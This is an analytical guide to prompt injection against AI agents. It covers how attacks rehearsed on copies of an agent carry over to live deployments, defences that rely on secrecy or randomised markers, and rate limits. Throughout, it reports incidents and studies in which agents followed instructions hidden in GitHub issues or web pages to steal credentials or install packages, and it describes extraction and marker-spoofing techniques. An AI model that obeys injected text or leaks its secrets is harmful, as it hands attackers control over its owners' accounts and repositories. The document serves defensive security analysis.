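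An attacker can copy nearly everything about an open-source agent except the owner's choices. OpenClaw, the personal assistant that the unauthorised Cline release installed, connects to services such as WhatsApp and Telegram. HiddenLayer's *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw* describes an injection in a web page that made the agent save an attacker's standing instructions in one of its own files. An attacker can develop a similar attack on a private installation, but the target's model, connected accounts and stored information about its owner may differ.

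If such an agent runs on a model with downloadable weights, the attacker can copy the model as well. Large models need expensive hardware, so many people run compressed versions, which could in principle behave differently. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), by the AI company Reflection, found that compression made little difference to how often its 501-billion-parameter model refused harmful requests. The full version refused 88.9%, and two compressed versions refused 88.5% and 89.7%. These requests came from users, so the results are only indirect evidence about injections.

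### How common the exposure is

Wang and colleagues give the most detailed count of GitHub workflows that let a stranger's text reach an AI component without an effective check. Of the 1,033 reusable components they examined, 160 could act through tools, 572 only returned a model's text, and 301 did not use a language model. The workflow's developer could set the prompt in 453 of them, and 371 passed the model's output on to later steps.

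The team then built TaintAWI, a program that uses taint analysis to check workflow files without running them. It marks all text that an outsider controls, such as an issue's title, and follows it as the workflow copies it from one field to another. It raises an alert if the marked text reaches an agent with tools or a model whose answer a later command relies on. Finally, it discards paths that an access check blocks.

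TaintAWI found such a path in 881 of 13,392 workflows. An effective check protected 362 of them, and the tool flagged the other 519. The researchers reviewed every alert by hand and confirmed 496 (95.6%) as exploitable, or about 3.7 for every 100 workflows analysed. The other 23 were false alarms. Issue titles and bodies were the source in 429 of the confirmed cases.

The number of vulnerabilities the tool missed is harder to estimate because nobody has a complete list. Wang and colleagues checked 400 alerts that four other scanners had raised and TaintAWI had not, and found 13 real vulnerabilities. TaintAWI therefore misses some vulnerabilities, but the total is unknown because all five scanners may miss the same ones. An owner therefore has less reason to trust a clean result than an alert.

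The reviewers confirmed the 496 cases by examining the workflows, not by attacking them, and they acknowledge that a missing secret or a broken job could make an attack difficult in practice. Of the 343 previously unreported cases, they gave priority to 187 whose repositories had at least one star (a GitHub user's bookmark) or had completed a workflow run. The other 156 were apparently in repositories with neither, and some of those workflows may never have run.

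Fendley and colleagues report a much larger number, 4,174 GitHub workflows that JAW could hijack. The gap may be partly because the studies define exposure differently. JAW's count includes workflows where an attack has to wait until a maintainer calls the agent, whereas TaintAWI treats a workflow as protected if only maintainers can trigger the agent.

Both studies repeatedly found the same few components. In Wang and colleagues' data, 93 of the 519 alerts came from an older version of one official GitHub template, and more than 100 workflows had adopted an example published by Google or a close variant of it. An attacker can therefore rehearse for many targets on a single copy of a popular template. This reuse also makes private workflows easier to guess, because an outsider who suspects that a company started from the official example can try that example.

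### Khan's mirror as a test of transfer

Khan's mirror was about as close to its target as a copy can be, differing only in its logging and its use of his own model key. His injection worked there in every trial. After someone sent the same text to Cline's live agent, signs of tampering appeared within days.

The case is evidence that the injection itself transfers well, but it doesn't establish a rate. Khan does not say how many trials he ran, and the nine or more test issues on his mirror did not all contain the same text. Even nine successes in nine trials of one wording would be compatible with a text that fails more than a quarter of the time, because an attack that works 72% of the time has about a 5% chance of working nine times in a row.

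### One approach, three vendors

In April 2026, Guan published Comment and Control, an attack method he developed with researchers at Johns Hopkins University. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that he confirmed it on Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. According to Guan, the agent reads outside text on GitHub, follows instructions hidden in it and writes stolen credentials back to GitHub, so the attacker doesn't need a server.

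The more detailed accounts show that the same general approach worked on all three products, but the attack itself had to change. The version for Gemini imitated a trusted part of the prompt to override the agent's safety instructions, and the version for Copilot had to get around that agent's three additional layers. OODA Loop wrote that "the same prompt injection" worked on all three, which suggests, contrary to these accounts, that one text could be reused unchanged.

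An owner who switches vendors may therefore defeat a particular attack text without removing the weakness. An attacker who knows the approach will have to adapt it, but can do that on a copy of the agent too.

### What the competitions measured

Most of the available numbers on transfer come from public competitions. The company Gray Swan ran two large ones in which participants attacked AI agents in simulated tasks for prize money. The two competitions used different rules and models, so their results are best read separately.

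*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest held in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attack attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios, and more than 60,000 succeeded. The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models. The attacks also worked well on the two models that had not been in the contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini.

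Attacks transferred best from models that were hard to attack, and between models from the same developer. Some attack texts also worked across tasks. One of them, with only the requested action changed, caused violations in 58% of the scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on both Llama 3.3 70B and Command-R, which come from other developers. But Zou and colleagues say most attacks were closely tailored to one model and one task.

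The later competition focused on indirect injection, the kind that a GitHub issue can carry. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attack counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and, in nearly every scenario, gave no sign of it in its reply to the user. The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

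To measure transfer, the organisers took 2,679 of the successful attacks and ran each one once on every model that could handle the task. The results depended heavily on which model an attack had first succeeded against.

| Attacks that first succeeded on | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (44 attacks) | At least 50% when repeated | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 10% | Up to 69% |
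| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 1–5% | More than 10% on each |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

An attack that works on the strongest model has a good chance of working on almost any other, but one rehearsed on a weak model will usually fail against a strong one. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on well-defended models exploit more basic weaknesses in how language models follow instructions, while weaker models are also vulnerable to simpler tricks. Some of the transfer may be due to the participants, who could see what worked on one model and adapt it for another.

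For an owner, the most important comparison is between a first attempt and a repeat of one that worked. On Claude Opus 4.5, about one attempt in 200 succeeded during the competition, but attacks that had succeeded once worked again at least half the time. An attacker who tried many texts on an exact copy and kept one that worked would have raised the chance of success on the next attempt roughly a hundredfold. The estimate is rough because the one-in-200 rate includes many exploratory attempts.

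Cline's agent ran on the model that did best in the competition, yet Khan's injection worked on it every time. This is possibly because installing a package looks like ordinary work for a coding agent, whereas the competition's goals were clearly against the user's interests. A model's low average attack success rate reflects how often untested attacks fail, so it is a poor guide to whether an attack already tested on the same model and prompt will work.

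The competitions made some things easier for attackers than a real deployment would. Participants in the later one saw the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Real attackers would often have to discover such details, although for a GitHub agent many are in the workflow file.

The models also date from 2025 or earlier. Most of the newer models in Nakibly and Babo's replays resisted every attack, but nobody had selected those attacks for success.

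### What lowers transfer

Changing the model has the largest measured effect on whether attacks carry over, and even a new version from the same vendor can make a large difference. The 2,679 attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The drop somewhat overstates the improvement, because the collection included attacks chosen for having worked on the older model. The same model can also behave differently under different settings. On Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, 35% of the attacks succeeded when it answered directly and 30% when it reasoned first. Pinning a dated version, as Cline did, keeps an agent's behaviour stable but also lets an attacker's copy stay accurate for longer.

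A changed prompt can break an attack that depends on the words around it, but there is less evidence about how large this effect is. Neither competition changed only the prompt while keeping the model and task the same. But Dziemian and colleagues found that the strategies that worked best against coding agents were mostly different from those that worked best against agents that operate a computer's screen or use other tools. Fendley and colleagues also treat the surrounding instructions as a constraint an attack has to satisfy. Changing only a project's name in the prompt will probably make little difference.

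Even attacks developed on a perfect copy can fail on the real agent, because language models usually choose at random among several possible next words. The same text can succeed once and then fail. Many of the competition's attacks did not work when the organisers repeated them on the same model they had defeated. Attackers can reduce this uncertainty by running each text many times in private and keeping the most reliable one. The organisers ran each attack only once per model, so their figures do not measure how reliable the best texts were.

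Hidden filters may lower transfer a lot, but these studies can't show by how much. Dziemian and colleagues asked vendors to switch off their usual filters to test the models alone. An attacker who rehearses on a downloaded model also faces no vendor filter, and may not expect one on the live target. An attacker who rehearses through the same commercial service as the target will usually meet the same filter in practice. That filter reduces the number of attacks that work at all, but adds less to the difference between the copy and the target. Attackers are more likely to be unprepared for a filter that the target's owner has added privately.

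Differences in the software around the model have a similar effect. *Beam Model Technical Report* warns that a model's score on its hacking tests depends on the tools, prompt, context length and limits on interaction. An attacker who runs the right model in different agent software has only a partial copy of the target agent.

### An inventory to fill in

Owners can use the table below to record how much of a deployment an outsider could reproduce. A component is *public* if a stranger can read it, including in old commits, published job records and other people's articles. It is *guessable* if a stranger can't read it but could infer it from the agent's visible behaviour, a popular template or a few trials. It is *hidden* if neither applies. These labels don't measure whether hiding a component helps. The middle column gives ratings for Cline's triage agent in January 2026, based on what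 Khan published.

| Component | Cline's triage agent | Your deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt, and where outside text enters it | Public | |
| Model and exact version | Public | |
| Agent software and its version | Public | |
| Tools and the limits on them | Public | |
| Who can start the agent, and whose text it reads | Public | |
| Names of credentials and what they permit | Public or guessable | |
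| Values of credentials | Hidden | |
| Jobs that share a cache, output or credential | Public | |
| Approval rules and organisation settings | Guessable in part, from job records | |
| Private data the agent can reach | Hidden, if there was any | |
| The provider's filters and unannounced updates | Hidden, but open to testing through an account | |

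## Judging defences that depend on secrecy

An owner who has sorted an agent's parts into public, guessable and hidden still has to decide how much protection the hidden parts give. The Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs addressed a similar question in 1883, when he argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The American mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system".

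Kerckhoffs's principle allows a designer to rely on a secret key but not on a secret cipher. Many people have to know how a cipher works, and replacing it after a leak means replacing every machine that uses it. A key is a short random value that its owner can change in minutes and that an enemy has almost no chance of guessing.

### Which parts of an agent work like a key

The value of a publishing token or API key meets both conditions because it is long and random and the owner can revoke it, although Cline's mistake with its npm token shows that people can get revocation wrong. A random marker also works like a key if the software generates a new one for each run.

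Most other hidden parts are merely unpublished. A maintainer can easily reword a prompt, but an attacker doesn't need the exact wording if an attack that works on one triage prompt also works on another with the same purpose. The tools are easy to guess from the agent's job and hard to change, because the agent needs them. The model is probably one of a few, and an attacker can rent each of them. A fixed marker around outside text is easy to change, but owners rarely have a reason to change it until they learn it has leaked.

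The comparison with ciphers is limited because an agent may hold its keys while it reads a stranger's text. An enemy without the key can't read an encrypted message, but an injection can make the agent use or print a token, so the attacker never has to guess its value. Key-like secrets therefore protect against people who approach the system from outside, but much less against someone who has taken control of the agent.

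### Why OWASP does not count the prompt as a secret

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used guidance on software security, advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or a security control (*LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*). Even if the prompt's exact wording never leaks, attackers can work out many of its rules by using the application and watching how it responds.

OWASP gives the example of a bank's chatbot whose prompt states a transaction limit of $5,000 a day. A customer who reads the prompt gains little if the bank's payment system enforces that limit. But if only the model enforces it, a customer may be able to persuade the model to ignore it, even without reading the prompt. OWASP therefore recommends keeping credentials and permission structures out of the prompt and enforcing access rules in separate software.

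A maintainer can apply this to a GitHub agent by reading its prompt as if it were already public. An instruction never to reveal a token suggests that the agent can reach one, and the maintainer should ask why it can.

### What an attacker loses when details are hidden

Hiding details still has some value. MITRE ATLAS describes a technique called Create Proxy AI Model, in which an attacker builds a stand-in for the target's model. The listed mitigations include limiting the release of model artifacts and of technical information about the model and its training data. MITRE claims only that each measure "can reduce" an attacker's ability to build an accurate proxy.

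One of MITRE's case studies for the technique shows how much a published description can reveal. In 2020, researchers at Palo Alto Networks used a public paper to build a detector of malicious network traffic that performed about as well as their company's own. They then altered malicious samples by trial and error until the samples escaped detection. MITRE also warns that company engineering blogs often contain practical details that help attackers tailor their attacks. An owner loses almost nothing by leaving the exact filter and its settings out of such a post.

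Each part of an agent that the owner hides also makes attackers more likely to rehearse on a less accurate copy or to run trials that the owner could see.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) provides a rare measurement of how much secrecy helps a defence. One of the 12 defences it tested was MELON, which runs the model twice. The second run replaces the user's request with a dummy task that the attacker is not supposed to know. If the model makes the same tool calls again, they probably came from instructions in the outside text, and MELON raises an alarm. An automated search that tried candidate texts and refined the best ones succeeded 76% of the time without any information about MELON, and 95% of the time with full access to its paper and code.

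Secrecy therefore let MELON stop 24% of the attacks instead of 5%, but a defence that fails about three times in four is still too weak to depend on. The experiment also gave the uninformed attacker many tries against the defended agent. A real attacker without a copy of MELON would have to make those tries on the live target, so the difference of 19 percentage points may understate how much secrecy helps an owner who monitors the agent.

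Owners who train or fine-tune their own model can make it differ from the public version. Vörös's *Locking it down* describes one such method, "LLM salting", from the security company Sophos. It uses fine-tuning to shift the model's internal representation of refusal, so that an attack prepared on the standard model no longer works. The idea comes from password storage, where attackers once used precomputed tables to reverse many sites' scrambled passwords. Sites made the tables useless by mixing a random value, called a salt, into each password.

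Euro Security's *The danger lurks in AI* reports a test of 300 precomputed jailbreaks, which are texts that get a model to break its own rules. All of them worked on two unmodified open models, but only 2.75% and 1.35% worked on the salted versions. These figures measure how well old attacks transfer to a changed model, not how long an attacker would need to find new ones by querying it. The test also covered jailbreaks by users, not injections through outside text. Most maintainers of GitHub agents rent their model, so they can't use the method.

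### Where secrecy fails

Open-source projects can hide very little, because their workflow files are public. A maintainer could move the prompt to a private server, but the trigger, the permissions and the name of the agent software would stay visible. Contributors would also no longer be able to check the prompt.

Hidden prompts also leak. In 2023, outsiders extracted the full prompts of Microsoft's Bing Chat, including its code name "Sydney", and of Snapchat's My AI. Outsiders can also learn the format in which an agent passes data to its model. The attacks on several agents in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) required this knowledge. When software on the user's own machine builds the format, an outsider can read the source code, reverse-engineer the program or intercept its traffic. When the vendor's servers build it, the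 outsider has to get the model to reveal it. The researchers did so with Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, though they call this the hardest case because such attempts can fail.

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, measured how many attempts it takes to extract a secret. They placed three invented credentials in the prompt of a chatbot running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the model's own safety filters switched off. An automated attacker sent ten messages per round, saw the replies and refined the most promising messages. The five defences that relied on a model failed between rounds 39 and 277, or after roughly 390 to 2,770 messages. Each leaked almost nothing for a long time and then most or all of the secrets at once, so a month without leaks is weak evidence that the next month will be safe.

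The models' standard safety settings did not prevent extraction either. With no added defence, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 revealed everything within ten rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took up to 300 rounds to disclose all three credentials in one reply.

Deep and colleagues, most of whom work for Swept AI, a company that sells testing of such systems, conclude that every defence relying on the model eventually broke. But when they combined all the model-based defences, only 23 of 5,000 attacks extracted fragments of the prompt, and none extracted a credential. They recommend a filter in ordinary code that blocks any reply containing text from the prompt, and it allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. However, they counted a credential as leaked only if it appeared in the reply letter for letter, which is what the filter blocks, so the test could not have detected a credential leaked in altered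 form.

These counts probably overstate the number of live attempts a prepared attacker needs. Someone who knows the model can put an invented secret in a copy, practise extracting it there and send the target only the messages that worked best. But the chatbot answered every message in full. Extracting the prompt of an agent that only attaches labels to issues would be much slower, because each reply reveals so little.

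Secrecy also hinders people who would report flaws. Adnan Khan found Cline's flaw by reading its public workflow files and reported it almost four weeks before the attack. If the files had been private, both the attacker and Khan might have missed it. But Khan's report could help only if Cline acted on it, which Cline did only after he published. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human testers the details of every defence for a similar reason, since testers who don't know how a defence works may fail to break it and wrongly conclude that it is strong.

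### Prompts that change on every run

Some defences change part of the prompt at random each time, so an attacker can't practise on the exact version the live agent will use. Most of them vary the markers around outside text. According to *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026), an earlier method called Spotlighting marked such text and cut the success rate of attacks from over 50% to below 2%. Its inventors warned that an attacker who knows a fixed marking scheme can imitate it.

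#### Guessing the marker

Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025), in *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*, proposed Polymorphic Prompt Assembling (PPA). For each request, the software picks a pair of separators at random from a list, places the outside text between them and tells the model where that text begins and ends. The researchers also calculated the risk from an attacker who knows the whole list but not the current choice:

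P = 1/n + ((n − 1)/n) × p

P is the chance that one attack succeeds, n is the number of separator pairs, and p is the average chance that an attack works when the attacker guesses the wrong pair. The formula assumes that a correct guess always succeeds. With 100 pairs and p at 5%, P is 5.95%. With a million pairs, P would still be about 5%, because a longer list reduces only the risk from lucky guesses.

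The parts of a rehearsed attack that depend on the exact separator, such as text that imitates the end of the marked passage, therefore stop working. But the attacker can still run PPA on the copy, test each attack text against many random separators and keep one that works with most of them. This raises p, which the formula treats as a fixed property of the separators.

The tests of PPA show how much an attacker can gain by choosing the best type of attack. Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues ran 1,200 attack texts, covering 12 types, five times each against an agent that summarised text. Across all types, just under 2% of attempts succeeded against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, about 4.3% against DeepSeek-V3 and 8.2% against Llama 3.3 70B. But on Llama, attacks that asked the model to play a role succeeded 33.4% of the time. An attacker who had tried all 12 types on a copy would have picked role-play, with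 about four times the average chance of success. The researchers took their texts from earlier work and made variants of them, but left attacks adapted to PPA for future study.

The wording of the sentence that explains the separators to the model also mattered a great deal. In a separate test on GPT-3.5 with the same list of separators, attack success rates ranged from 21% to 95% across five wordings. An owner who uses random separators but explains them poorly to the model may get almost no protection.

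PPA's list of separators is public, and a separator that leaks once can be used again. In *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling*, Dorzhiev and Liu (2026) replaced the list with a new pair of separators for every request, computed from the time, a session number and a random value. On Llama 3.3 70B, one attack fell from 88 successes in 100 attempts to 38. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash it fell from 45 to 38, a difference that could be due to chance. The attack was a fixed text that relied on disguised spelling and a tone of urgency, so the improvement may come more from the form of the new separators than from their unpredictability.

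The model still repeated its markers whenever a text contained an instruction to do so, but a marker leaked from one request was useless in the next. Dorzhiev and Liu also recommend adding a secret key to the calculation if outsiders can read the source code, because otherwise anyone who obtained the other inputs from a log could reproduce the marker. Their advice follows Kerckhoffs closely, since the method can be public and only the key is kept secret.

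#### Random labels on trusted data

Choi and colleagues tested randomisation against a different kind of attack, in which a stranger's text is disguised as trusted data rather than as an instruction. For example, the model can mistake part of a GitHub comment for a separate comment by a maintainer. The defence adds six random characters to the name of each genuine field, such as the author field, and tells the model to trust only fields with those characters. If the characters are lower-case letters and digits, they have about 2.2 billion possible combinations.

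When the data was in JSON, a common format for labelled records, these attacks on six models succeeded 31–43% of the time without the defence and 0–3% with it. The rate stayed at 0–3% even when the attacker had the right characters.

The result was different on web pages, where the defence replaced the predictable numbers that identify buttons and links with random ones. Attacks that had succeeded 33–100% of the time stopped working, but they succeeded 60–100% of the time when the attacker knew the random number. Against Claude Opus 4.5, the success rate was 33% with predictable numbers and 73% with a known random one. For that model, a leaked number was worse than no defence, perhaps because the model treated the number as evidence that the attacker's text was genuine.

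Identifiers generated at run time seem to help in practice. The attack worked on three browser agents that number page elements in order, but failed on OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, which uses random identifiers.

In a test of whole agents running on GPT-5.2, random field names cut the success rate of 108 attacks only from 49.1% to 28.7%. The attacks that still worked added a false entry to a list, such as an extra payment in an account history, which the agent then included in its total. These attacks did not depend on any particular field name, so an attacker could rehearse them without knowing the random characters.

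#### Secrets the model can see

Making a secret hard to guess doesn't help if the attacker's text can get the model to use it. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2025) examines detectors that ask a model to repeat a random key and ignore the outside text that follows. If the model fails to repeat the key, the detector treats this as a sign that an injection has diverted the model.

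The researchers gave their attacker the wording of this request but not the key, a string of seven random letters. Their injected text still made the model produce the key in 94% of 500 trials, because the key and the injection were in the same prompt. Against DataSentinel, a detector of this type, the attack cut detection to below 13% for six of seven kinds of injected task, but the detector caught 53.5% of the seventh kind, writing a summary. An attacker could prepare such a text entirely on a copy, since the same words work whatever the key is.

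One alternative is to use markers that don't need to be secret. *LTBD* (2026) describes a model trained to recognise four special markers as boundaries between trusted and untrusted text. The researchers assumed an attacker who knew all four and found that forging them gave almost no advantage over an ordinary injection. This is the right test by Kerckhoffs's standard, but the training included the same five forgery patterns as the test, so a new pattern might work better.

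### A test for anything hidden

Owners can judge each hidden part of a defence by asking how an attacker would learn it, how many attempts on the live target that would take, and what would still protect the system once the attacker knew it.

Suppose a maintainer has added a private filter that rejects suspicious issues before the agent reads them. An outsider may guess which product it is, since only a few are popular, or submit issues and see which ones the agent answers. If the filter's score appears in a public job log, the attacker learns more from each attempt. Nasr and colleagues gave their automated search the scores and decisions of four filters, and it got past three of them more than 90% of the time. Keeping the score private would slow such a search, but once the attacker has found a text that passes, the agent's permissions determine how much damage the attack can do.

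| Hidden element | How an attacker could learn it | Live attempts needed | What must still protect the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt of a chat assistant | By extracting it or inferring its rules from replies | About 100 to 3,000 in Deep and colleagues' tests, perhaps far fewer after rehearsal | Limits that software outside the model enforces |
| Private filter | By guessing the product or watching which texts pass | Unknown, and fewer if the score is visible | The agent's restricted permissions |
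| Fixed marker around outside text | From source code or a reply that repeats it | None or one | The model's own resistance and the agent's restricted permissions |
| New random marker for each run | Only during the run itself | Learning it in advance is no use, and some attacks don't need it | The same as for a fixed marker |
| Publishing token within the agent's reach | Through an injection that makes the agent reveal it | Possibly one | A required human approval, or a token with few rights |

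If an owner can't fill in the last column for an element, secrecy is the only defence there. The owner should then decide what the agent may do as if that element were already public.

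## Judging rate limits and caps on attempts

A rate limit slows an attacker's attempts without making any single attempt less likely to succeed. A cap is stricter and ends access after a fixed number of attempts, as a bank does when it blocks a card after three wrong PINs. A cap of 50 messages per user would have cut off Deep and colleagues' attacks on defended chatbots, the quickest of which took roughly 390 messages.

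A limit of three attempts protects a four-digit PIN because a thief has no second copy of the card on which to try the other 9,997 codes. Someone who attacks a public agent may well have a copy of it, on which they can rehearse without using up their limited attempts.

### What a limit counts

A limit can count requests by account, network address or repository, and different parties can count different things. The owner of a GitHub agent can count the jobs started in the repository by one account or by all accounts together. GitHub can also track an account across every repository and see its network address, which maintainers can't see. The model's vendor counts all requests made with the workflow's key against the owner's account, so its ordinary limit restricts the owner and not any particular stranger.

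In February 2026, an account called hackerbot-claw attacked seven repositories, including awesome-go, a popular list of software written in Go. According to InfoQ (2026), it spent 18 hours refining its code against awesome-go until it could steal a token that let it change the repository. All of that work took place in one repository, so limiting each outside account to a few automated jobs a day might have stopped it.

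The prt-scan campaign also relied heavily on one account, which opened about 18 pull requests an hour for more than a day. HEAL Security reports that every request in the campaign had the same harmless-looking title. But the attacker spread them over many projects, so a maintainer who counted requests in one repository would have seen nothing unusual. Only GitHub could have limited the account's requests across all projects.

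Owners also need to decide what counts as an attempt. If a workflow runs again whenever someone edits an issue or comments on it, a limit on new issues alone won't stop an attacker from trying repeatedly in the same issue.

### The chance of at least one success

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances of the next. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

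P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a hypothetical, independent 2% chance of success, an attacker who can make five attempts succeeds about 10% of the time, and one who can make 200 succeeds about 98% of the time. The chance of at least one success passes 50% at the 35th attempt. A cap of five attempts is therefore a useful defence against someone who has to experiment on the live agent.

Now suppose the attacker makes the 200 attempts on a private copy. The attacker still has a 98% chance of finding a text that works at least once, but none of these attempts count towards the owner's limit. The attacker then repeats the promising texts and keeps one that works on the copy 60% of the time. The chance that this text carries over to the live agent depends on how closely the copy matches it. If that chance is 80%, the attacker has a 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% chance of succeeding on the first live attempt,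 without reaching the cap.

| Attacker (illustrative figures) | 1 live attempt | 5 live attempts | 50 live attempts | 200 live attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untested texts that each have a 0.2% chance | 0.2% | 1% | 10% | 33% |
| Untested texts that each have a 2% chance | 2% | 10% | 64% | 98% |
| One rehearsed text, 60% on the copy, 80% transfer | 48% | 79% | 80% | 80% |

The last row assumes that the text either carries over completely or not at all. If it doesn't carry over, repeating it is useless, so the attacker's chance of success levels off at 80%. Reducing the cap from five attempts to one would lower that chance from 79% to 48%, a real improvement, but the attack would still succeed almost half the time.

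The gap between tested and untested texts is plausible. By the formula, an attacker with the average success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 in Dziemian and colleagues' competition would need roughly 140 attempts to match the chance of success of one attempt with a text that had already worked there.

### When the formula gives the wrong answer

The formula underestimates the risk when attackers learn from their failures. An attacker who can see the agent's reply, or the log of its job, can improve the next text, so p rises from one attempt to the next. The attack on awesome-go followed this pattern. If the owner notices the failures and closes the route, the formula overestimates the risk, because the attacker gets fewer attempts than expected.

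The simple formula overestimates the risk when the same obstacle defeats every attempt. For example, a filter that always rejects a particular text will still reject it on the two-hundredth attempt. This applies to the rehearsed attack in the table. Putting its 48% into the formula would give a risk of 96% after five attempts instead of 79%.

Averages can mislead in the same direction. Suppose half of a group of agents are immune to an attacker's texts and the other half fall to 4% of them. The average success rate is 2%, but after 200 attempts on each agent the attacker will have broken into about half the agents, not the 98% that the formula gives for p = 2%. Whenever targets differ like this, putting the average p into the formula overstates the average chance of success after several attempts. This matters for published success rates, which are nearly always averages over many tasks.

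### Success rates measured over repeated attempts

In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the standards agency NIST and now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, an early measurement of attacks on an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024). The agent worked in simulated settings, such as an office and a bank account, and came across injected instructions while doing a task for its user. The staff chose five injected tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to downloading and running a malicious program.

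Single attempts succeeded 57% of the time on average. When the staff tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, two tries would have been enough to pass 80%, so the tasks must have differed a great deal. The agent was easy to hijack on some tasks and resisted on others even after many attempts.

In the same tests, the strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time on this model. Testers from the institute and its British counterpart then developed new attacks on some of the simulated office tasks and tried them on tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack worked 81% of the time, and the new attacks also succeeded in three other simulated settings. Preparing new attacks therefore raised the success rate by 70 percentage points, while repeating attacks raised it by 23. This comparison is loose because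 the two experiments used different sets of attacks.

Those models are now old, but some developers still publish results by number of attempts in system cards, the documents that describe a new model and its safety tests. VentureBeat reported figures from one of these, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6. Single attempts succeeded 17.8% of the time against an agent that operated a computer's graphical interface with extended reasoning switched on. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with additional safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded.

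Results for other models come from benchmarks run by Gray Swan, the company behind the two competitions. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that on one benchmark, which used very strong attacks, single attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. The attacker's success rate rose to 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. Bruce Schneier's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, published in July 2026, gives figures for newer models on a Gray Swan test of indirect injection, at one attempt and within 15.

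The table compares these measurements with what the formula predicts from the result for one attempt.

| Model and test | One attempt | Measured after more attempts | Predicted by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five tasks | 57% | 80% after 25 | Almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, very strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 | 38% after 10, 99% after 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% |
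| GPT-5.6 Sol, indirect injection | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, indirect injection | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5, indirect injection | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

Repetition helped the attacker in every row, but always less than independent attempts would have. The most likely reason is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others, as the NIST results suggest. Limits still make a large difference against this kind of attacker. On Opus 4.5, allowing ten attempts instead of 100 would have roughly halved the success rate.

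Choosing a different model can matter more than tightening the limit. On this benchmark, a single attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, was more likely to succeed than 15 attempts on Opus 5. The benchmark doesn't measure how either model would do against an attack text that someone had already perfected on that model.

#### Reading a score of zero

Some recent tests found no successful attacks. Besides the coding result for Opus 4.6, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that 0% of attacks on browser agents succeeded across 129 test scenarios. A run of failures can rule out a high success rate but not a low one. An attacker with a true success rate of 2.3% would still fail 129 independent attempts in a row about 5% of the time, as would an attacker with a 1.5% rate over 200 attempts.

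Longer runs give tighter bounds, but only for the kinds of attack that people tried. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) discussed a public challenge in which about 6,000 attempts had failed. By the same calculation, the success rate of similar attempts would be below about 0.05%. Willison accepted that training models against injection seems to make attacks much harder, but warned that the failures don't guarantee that "someone with a more sophisticated approach" would also fail. He advised against using a production system in which an injection could do irreversible damage.

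Owners can't find these figures for every model. VentureBeat compared developers' safety documents in mid-2026 and found that Anthropic reported attack success by number of attempts. OpenAI gave only a single score for GPT-5.5, based on known attacks, which doesn't show how quickly the risk grows with repeated attempts. Google published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models. Owners who use GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3 therefore have to rely on outside benchmarks or their own tests.

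### The campaign of 1 September 2026

An attack on GitHub in September 2026 shows that a limit does little when each target receives only one attempt. Researchers at the security company Radware found the attack while studying prompt injection, and The Register reported it in October. *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) gives a detailed account based on that report.

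Somebody posted issues, pull requests and comments containing hidden commands to well-known projects, including the package manager Homebrew, the Brave browser and GitHub's own documentation. By 13 October, Radware had identified 83 such posts in 61 public repositories. The attacker published 77 of them within 43 minutes on 1 September and the other six in the next two minutes. The posts came from 74 accounts. Many had a genuine history of software development, so Radware's researchers think the attacker had probably taken those accounts over. They suspect one person ran the whole campaign.

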